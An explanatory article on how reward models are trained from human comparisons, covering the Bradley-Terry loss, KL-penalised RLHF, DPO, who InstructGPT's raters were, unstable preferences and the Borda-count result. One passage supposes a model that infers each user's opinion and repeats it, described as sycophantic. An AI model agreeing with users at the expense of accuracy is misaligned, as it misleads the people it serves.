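# Reward models trained on human opinions: whose preferences they encode, and what matching people's stances has to do with alignment

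## How human comparisons become a reward

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, so that it learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people tend to prefer. They then use the scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

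A language model is first trained to predict text, so it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, which includes RLHF, uses judgments of which answer is better. The newest kind uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. But the procedure does not distinguish whether a person preferred an answer for its clear prose or for its conclusion, so it can also shape what a model says on questions where people disagree.

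### Collecting a choice

Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory. Answer A argues that it should, because turnout rises and politicians then have to appeal to everyone. Answer B argues that it should not, because the right to vote includes the right not to vote. Both are polite, clear and about the same length, but they differ in stance, the position an answer takes on a question where people disagree. A rater (a person who judges answers for training) picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

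Teaching examples tend to be easier to judge than the compulsory voting pair. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert pairs a precise one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue with a vague one, and hardly anyone would pick the vague one. Both comparisons are converted into a reward in the same way.

The best-known description of this process is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. The team then split each ranking into pairs of answers, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Most prompts asked for ordinary things like a story or a list of ideas, though some touched on controversial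 topics.

Other developers show two answers at a time and ask how much better one is, on a scale of five or eight points. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, they usually then keep only which answer the rater preferred and discard how strongly, so a rater who leans slightly towards A and one who finds B outrageous contribute the same record. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Choosing an answer also shows only that the rater thought it better than the other one shown. Both may be wrong, and a rater who favours compulsory voting only in national elections has no way to record that view.

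### Fitting the scores

A reward model usually begins as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took one trained with supervised fine-tuning, removed the final layer, which produces next-word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers:

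P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

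loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's.

Suppose 100 raters judge the compulsory voting pair and 60 choose A. The average loss is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d), where d is the gap r(A) − r(B). The loss is 0.693 with no gap and 1.249 with a gap of 3. A gap of 3 predicts that 95% of raters choose A, and the loss heavily penalizes that prediction for the 40 who chose B. The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. (At 90% agreement, the gap would be ln 9, or about 2.20.) The minimum loss is 0.673, barely below the loss with no gap, so a question this contested gives the reward model rather little to learn from, even with a clear majority.

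This is an idealised case. In real data, few pairs get 100 judgments and the network uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so the 60–40 split is spread across many similar questions and the fit is only approximate. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such a fit carries over to new people by dividing their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on and the 50% expected from random guessing.

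Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the two sets of scores can't be distinguished from people's choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences, and RLHF has the same best outcome with either. The zero point is therefore a convention, and for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers written by their contractors scored zero on average.

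On a contested question, a reward model's scores therefore only rank the possible answers and give the gaps between them. A score of 2 for answer A does not mean that raters approved of compulsory voting, or even of the answer, and a higher score on another prompt does not mean that they liked that answer more. The gaps also combine many influences. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that one number compresses, along with the rater's culture and the interface they used. If A had also been better written, part of the 0.41 would be due to the writing, and we could not tell how much from the score alone.

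### Training the language model on the scores

In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only accurate on text resembling what the raters saw. So developers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a prompt, and p(y) the probability after training. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

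average of r(y) − β × average of ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

with both averages taken over answers the new model produces. The number β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the model stays in the region where the reward model can be trusted, and it keeps some variety instead of collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

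p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the exponential of reward over β, then divides by Z, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If A and B are the only possible answers, this multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.41/β). The table shows the result for a starting model that gives A half of the time and for one that gives it a fifth of the time.

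| β | Share of A after training, from 50% | Share of A after training, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

The same 60–40 split among raters can thus produce a model that argues for compulsory voting a quarter of the time or nearly always, depending on the starting model and on β, which developers set rather than raters. Only one cell of the table reproduces the raters' split. Real training only approximates the exact solution, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write and would take too much computation.

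Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the reward model altogether, which they called direct preference optimization, or DPO. They turned the solution above inside out, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model: r(y) = β ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] + β ln Z. The awkward Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the language model and its starting version:

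loss = −ln σ(β ln[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β ln[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In the compulsory voting case, with β at 0.1 and an even start, the minimum is again at 98% for A. DPO has the same objective as RLHF and relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as its advantages. The algebra also applies to models that were not trained this way. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use it to treat the difference between any two language models as an implicit reward that turns one into the other.

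### Two things that matching opinions can mean

The table describes a model's opinion distribution on one question, which is the share of its probability that falls on each possible answer. A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who hold each answer. Group stance matching is how closely a model's distribution resembles a group's. User stance matching is how often the model's stance agrees with that of the person it is talking to. Researchers use the word "alignment" for both, though the two can differ greatly.

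Suppose 60% of a population favours compulsory voting and 40% opposes it, and three models answer its members' questions. The first argues for compulsory voting in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest, regardless of who is asking. Its answers match the population's split exactly, but it agrees with the user only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second always argues in favour, so it agrees with 60% of users, but its opinion distribution is far from the population's. The third infers each user's opinion and repeats it. It agrees with every user, and its answers also split 60–40 overall, so a test that compared only the totals could not distinguish it from the first. The third model may well be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users in a way that sacrifices accuracy or their interests.

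Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to act on its user's intentions, which is not quite the same as either kind of matching. A user who asks for the best case against compulsory voting should get it, whatever that user or the public believes. The researchers acknowledged that their method achieves something narrower, alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

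Rafailov and colleagues add a case where a model clearly shouldn't aim to match a group's opinions. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. That seems decisive for matters of fact, but it is harder to decide whether a model should match people's opinions on compulsory voting, because no fact settles that question.

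### What developers use beside human comparisons

Lambert's *Lecture 7* reports that AI judgments have replaced human choices as the default source of reward, after some early debate about whether they worked. One reason was cost, which Lambert estimates at $1 to $10 or more for a human judgment and less than a cent for an AI one. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from those debates, that human judgments are noisier than AI judgments but less systematically biased. Leading developers still buy human comparisons and guard them as a competitive advantage, but the exact mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public.

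AI judges often work from written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced for its early Claude models, a model reads two answers and some principles from a list, then picks the answer that better fits the principles. The method has changed a good deal since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and mentions paid workers who still do "preference selection".

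Developers are also changing the separate scoring model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that output only a number. Simple programs check tasks with verifiable answers. For other tasks, the language model itself reasons about an answer using a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and the developers need only a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division, with rule-based checks for logic and code and a judging model for tasks without a checkable answer. However, its developers still trained that judge on preference pairs, using a loss much like the one above.

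No program can check whether voting should be compulsory, so on a question like that the reward has to come from human choices, an AI judge or written criteria. If a rubric required both sides of the argument, A and B would score equally badly, however the 100 raters had split. Whoever wrote the rubric would then decide what stance an answer should take.

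## Who gives the judgments, and whether they express opinions

When 60 of 100 raters choose answer A, the result measures people's opinions only if those raters are a suitable group to ask and each choice expresses an opinion. Developers rarely publish enough for anyone else to check either assumption. The best-documented case is still InstructGPT, from 2022.

### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Ouyang and colleagues selected them from a larger pool with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, including political ones, and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural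 groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could cover many groups, but could not legally hire by demographic background. They used loose cutoffs of about 75% agreement and a grade of six, and made the final selection subjectively.

Half of this test favoured candidates whose judgments matched the researchers'. That makes sense for spotting abusive or badly written answers, but on contested questions it could also exclude people for their opinions. Ouyang and colleagues did not report who failed.

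Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. A voluntary survey gives more exact figures, but only 19 of them answered it. About four of the 19 were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The published results leave out politics and religion, so they don't help much in comparing the contractors' opinions with those of any wider population.

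OpenAI asked the contractors to work out what the user wanted and judge how well each answer provided it, not to give their own opinions. It gave them written guidelines describing helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and told them to settle close calls by imagining which answer they would prefer to get from a helpful customer service agent. It told them to put helpfulness first while it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers differently at the two stages without having changed their mind. OpenAI also told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions.

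Under these guidelines, a contractor who opposed compulsory voting might still have picked the answer in favour of it because it met the user's request more closely. Few prompts asked for an opinion. Contractors tagged 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as requesting opinionated content and 1.1% as requesting a moral judgment, which would be roughly 2,600 and 370 of the 33,000.

Contractors comparing the same answers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. We can't infer much about opinions from either number. Agreement of about 73% would result if every pair of answers split raters 84 to 16, but also if raters were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. To tell these cases apart, we would need several judgments of each pair, and OpenAI usually paid for only one.

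Ouyang and colleagues counted their own preferences as an influence alongside the contractors', because they wrote the guidelines and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also counted OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts and so decided which questions came up. Those customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI's employees and was therefore tilted towards the company's own networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

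### What developers disclose in 2026

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) had released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. The instructions OpenAI published for InstructGPT's labelers remain a popular example of such guidance.

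Part of the reason is that many developers buy comparisons from specialist companies, whose standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish them. Lambert says a small contract costs about $500,000, with a new batch of data arriving each week for six weeks. Buyer and supplier refine the task as they go, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality. Deciding what counts as poor quality also determines whose judgments are kept, and outsiders can't see how this is decided.

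Ordinary users also supply judgments. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they preferred, and other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some developers train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models. For most current commercial models, the public does not know how many people judged the answers, where they lived or what instructions they received.

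### Datasets that record who is judging

Several research teams have published preference data along with information about the people who gave it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The team recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Two samples roughly match the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity, and the other participants come from 33 smaller studies in other countries. All participants used English, and the group leans white, Western and educated.

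In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants first described themselves and their values. Each then had about six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They were given no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so their ratings should be closer to people's own preferences than the InstructGPT rankings.

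Participants who asked the same thing still preferred different answers. One such question was whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked. Model rankings also depended on who the participants were. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

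Kirk and colleagues then simulated how a group's makeup affects the model it chooses for everyone. They let random groups of participants pick one model and measured how much others liked the choice. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the American sample less well than those picked by mixed groups. Groups of white Americans picked models that suited the population as a whole better than the mixed groups' choices did, but suited everyone who was not white less well. No model came close to suiting everyone. Even the most popular one in the American sample won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

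These preferences are about whole answers and only partly about stances. Refusals lowered scores and longer answers raised them, although such features explained only 6% of the variation. Participants were also divided on whether value alignment matters. On average, they rated its importance at 54 out of 100, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities like factual accuracy and fluency.

Even carefully selected raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, raters' choices among them can't show who would have preferred a reply that draws on their faith.

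To find out how often this happens, the team, most of whom work at Meta, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression").

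Choices varied widely within each country, but their distribution was similar across the five countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political. The models' answers varied far less. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. On average, four answers drawn from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When the team instead asked a single model to write four answers at once and make them represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

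They used this method to build a dataset called Community Alignment, with different people from those in the survey. Its 3,603 raters live in the same five countries and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The raters explained 44% of their choices in their own words. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic published in 2022. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who add that 28 people made most of the HH judgments.

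| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links judgments to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Ten or more raters on one prompt | No | No | Yes, for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for contested questions because it lets us see how people divide over the same set of answers. But people's choices can vary even if their opinions don't. In the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues scored a traditional answer 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, then averaged each participant's choices. If someone chose at random on seven prompts, about as many as each participant saw for each dimension, their average would typically fall about 0.15 above or below the middle. A group choosing at random would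 therefore include some people who looked traditional and others who looked secular. Real participants may well vary more than that, but we would have to ask the same people again to be sure.

### Whether a choice records an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. Later researchers suggested that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that results changed greatly when surveys offered "I don't know" as an option.

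The psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995 how people often do care about a question but have no ready-made preference, so they build one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This makes them sensitive to wording, so they choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they hear that 10% die. A rater who has just been thinking about low turnout might choose the answer in favour of compulsory voting, but might choose the other after thinking about fines for not voting.

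Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have neglected both problems. They want developers to establish whether people's responses are preferences at all before debating how to combine them.

The error depends on how people choose when they have no opinion. Suppose 30 of the 100 raters in the voting example have none. If they choose at random, about 15 pick each answer, so the other 70 favour A by 45 to 25. Those 70 alone would give a gap of 0.59, so the fitted gap of 0.41 understates their preference. But if all 30 pick A because it appears first on the screen, the other 70 favour B by 40 to 30. The reward model then learns the opposite of their preference, and collecting more data in the same way would not help.

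Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. The examples in the table come from PRISM, and in each, one participant gave the same answer different scores.

| Type | What lies behind it | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater responds because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built on the spot, which shifts with the context | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
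| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness about the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Under this approach, developers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. They would treat constructed preferences with caution and improve how they ask for them. To address artefacts, they would use a better task or more careful raters. Only genuine preferences would go straight into training.

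To sort responses in this way, researchers can test a rater's consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, swapping the order of two answers, or comparing the rater's positions on related items. Ghafouri and colleagues treat instability over time as a sign of a non-attitude and sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference. Order effects suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts. These tests can't identify raters who understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both can answer consistently.

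The design of the task also affects whether people have to state a preference. OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT contractors to mark answers of similar quality as tied, so those without a preference did not have to choose. It then dropped the ties from training. Some developers have used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so everyone has to favor one answer.

### Evidence from repeated and reworded items

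PRISM wasn't designed to test consistency, but some participants happened to rate the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar prompts rated by one person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, but only 65 of those 136 involved identical answers. In nearly all the others, the participant was scoring two different answers to the same prompt and may have had good reason to score them differently. In 44 of the 65 pairs with identical answers, the same model had written both, and these are the cases in the table above.

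The team also reports a much higher figure, with the typical PRISM participant inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. An appendix gives a corresponding rate of 55% for about 44,000 pairs. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with up to four opening answers each, or up to about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. Many of the similar pairs may therefore be answers to the same prompt, and the higher figure may largely reflect people liking one model's answer better than another's. The 44 cases are more trustworthy, but they can't show how common inconsistency is, because the team selected them for being inconsistent.

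All 25 non-attitudes concerned generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks (18 cases) or factual questions (7). None concerned a subjective or value-laden prompt, which is awkward for the claim by Ghafouri and colleagues that these problems are common in the judgments that matter most for alignment. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and the team classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine.

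This is partly a result of the method. One criterion for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content, as with a greeting. Almost no political question meets that criterion. A person with no view on compulsory voting who scored answer A at 90 and later at 30 would probably have counted as constructing a preference. The evidence for widespread non-attitudes on contested questions therefore still comes mainly from the older survey research.

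Another dataset, PluriHarms, is more informative about contested judgments. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three to be equivalent in meaning. On those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. The results varied greatly by subject. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24% for two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

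The average score for the reactor requests also fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. Random carelessness would not produce a shift like that. But the test was small, with three pairs that a single researcher judged to be equivalent. One of the reactor requests mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power, so a rater might reasonably see some difference between them.

Both datasets consist of ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from choices, which may be more stable. Sliders are noisy, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledged when they chose one, and a participant who scores an answer 87 and then 54 might prefer it to the alternative both times. Choosing between two answers is also easier than answering an abstract survey question, because the rater can compare them. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when one answer is clearly better. They are less confident about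 judgments of harm, political neutrality or appropriateness, and choosing between two equally well-written answers about compulsory voting seems to be a judgment of that kind. Their experiments did not repeat any choices between the same two answers, so we don't know how stable such choices are.

An unstable choice can still be informative. Someone who would pick A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a difference of ln 3 (about 1.10) between the two options' scores. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can defend training on such choices when the variation comes from weighing real considerations. They object when it comes from wording or order, or when there is no underlying preference. These cases can't be told apart from a single choice.

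### Whether filtering removes a group's voice

An obvious remedy is to drop the inconsistent raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effects of doing so using PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random. A ratio near zero means the rater scored requests on the same theme alike, and a ratio of one means the themes made no difference.

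The more consistent half of the raters were also stricter, rating requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. If the halves contributed equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

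In the best-known result, filtering changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted a score above 50 as a vote for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They do not explain how the percentage follows from these counts. Where opinion is closely divided, removing any half of the raters can change the majority. The results therefore show that the selection of raters affects the verdicts, but not that filtering improves them.

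Filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not exclude a particular demographic group. Race, gender, age, education, income, religion and politics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 raters, though a sample that small could miss a modest effect. But it would disproportionately remove people who see less harm in things, and a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would probably treat more requests as harmful.

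That might be an improvement if the permissive raters were just careless. We can't tell from the ratio whether they were, because it isn't based on repeated judgments of the same request. One rater might score every request about weapons 90 and every request about money 10. Another might judge each request by what the user seems to intend, and score half the requests on each theme 90 and half 10. The first rater has a ratio of zero and the second a ratio of about one, yet both might give exactly the same scores a month later. Filtering by this measure would remove the second rater for judging case by case. OpenAI's screening test carried a similar risk, since a candidate could score low on agreement with the researchers because of either poor judgment or a different outlook.

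Repeating identical items is a fairer test, and it is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, although they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater for a reliable estimate. A developer could then check whether the raters who answered inconsistently leaned towards one stance before giving them less weight. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether giving these raters less weight would produce a better reward model.

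## What a single score does with disagreement

Raters would disagree even if all their judgments were sincere and stable. A standard reward model has no information about who is judging, so it gives each answer one score for everybody. These scores often don't follow the majority when there are three or more answers, though they do when there are only two. If 60 raters choose answer A and 40 choose answer B, A gets the higher score.

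### The Borda theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity or differences in the instructions raters received. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, a reward model fitted to choices influenced by hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count.

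An answer's Borda count is its average success against the other answers:

Borda(y) = average over answers z of P(y chosen over z)

This amounts to a points system in which each rater gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. With ten answers, one that everybody ranks second earns eight points per rater, while one that half the raters rank first and the other half rank last earns an average of 4.5. Borda count therefore tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them.

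The proof starts from the loss. At its minimum, no small change to any one score can reduce it further. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives, for every answer y:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y chosen over z)

The left side is the share of comparisons that the scores predict y will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins, its Borda count. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

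*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what the equation means for RLHF.

The Borda count theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers, and a score for each answer that training can set freely. Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if some answers appear in comparisons more often than others, but wins against common answers then count for more. The assumption of free scores is less realistic, because a real reward model is one network, and changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can score one answer above another that every rater prefers. Borda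 count never does this, so real reward models can do worse than Borda count.

The theorem also applies only when the context is hidden from the reward model. In Anthropic's HH dataset, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the prompts in the two parts were so different that a reward model could infer which standard applied. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset, they hid the standard by having GPT-3.5 rejudge a random half of the comparisons by the opposite one. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on helpfulness did so in 52.4%. The one trained on both did so in 25.1%, a compromise between the two standards, even though each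 comparison had been judged by only one of them.

### How the other answers affect the winner

Suppose the language model writes three answers about compulsory voting. A argues for it, B argues well against it, and C argues against it badly. The 60 raters who favour compulsory voting rank A first, then B, then C. The 40 who oppose it rank B first, then C, then A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

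| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for) | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B (good case against) | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C (weak case against) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each of the others in a direct vote, so voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner. But B has the higher total, so B gets the higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same proportions, in which five people choose a colour and Borda count picks red although three of them like blue best.

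If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to the table and set A's score at 0, B scores about 0.31 and C about −1.24. These scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. No three scores can reproduce all the percentages, and the best fit has a larger error on A against B because this reduces the errors on the comparisons with C. If the raters never see C, A leads B by 0.41, as before. With an even start and a KL coefficient of 0.1, that lead meant arguing for compulsory voting 98% of the time. If the raters hold the same opinions but C is included, the result would instead be an argument against compulsory voting about 95% of the time.

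How often C appears also matters. If the pairs are drawn independently at random, B wins whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the answers, however the rest are split between A and B. A language model usually writes these answers. Zhang and colleagues worried about raters who never see the answer they want. The Borda theorem also implies that an answer nobody wants can decide which of the others wins.

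Paraphrases can have the same effect. A model that words C in many ways raises C's share of the comparisons without adding a new opinion. To correct for this, Halpern and colleagues describe giving an answer less weight when it has many close neighbours. Someone has to decide how to measure closeness, and it isn't obvious whether two arguments against compulsory voting, one about liberty and one about cost, should count as near-duplicates.

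Before training, some developers collect several judgments of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of direct votes they win. A wins both of its direct votes, so it now gets the highest score, and the reward model favours a different stance.

It isn't clear that A ought to win, however. If raters value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, B's average value is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. Nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last. Some voting theorists see favoring compromise options like B as Borda count's main attraction, and others complain that it rewards blandness. It is harder to defend the fact that B's lead depends on its wins over C, an option no rater preferred to B.

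### How strength of feeling gets lost

Now suppose that C is removed and the 60 supporters of compulsory voting hardly care which answer they get. They value A at 1 and B at 0.9. The 40 opponents care a great deal and value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than B. But the average value people place on A (its average utility) is only 0.6, while B's is 0.94 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1).

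*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the total loss in a case like this from who bears it. Here, giving A instead of B takes a full point from each opponent and gives each supporter a tenth of a point.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more practical example of an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Their feedback trains the assistant to mention the grants less. That saves most users a little time, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

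Fitting the scores better can't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations that both value answer A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. Exactly half of each population chooses B, so any method that uses only these choices has to treat the two populations alike and will be wrong about one of them.

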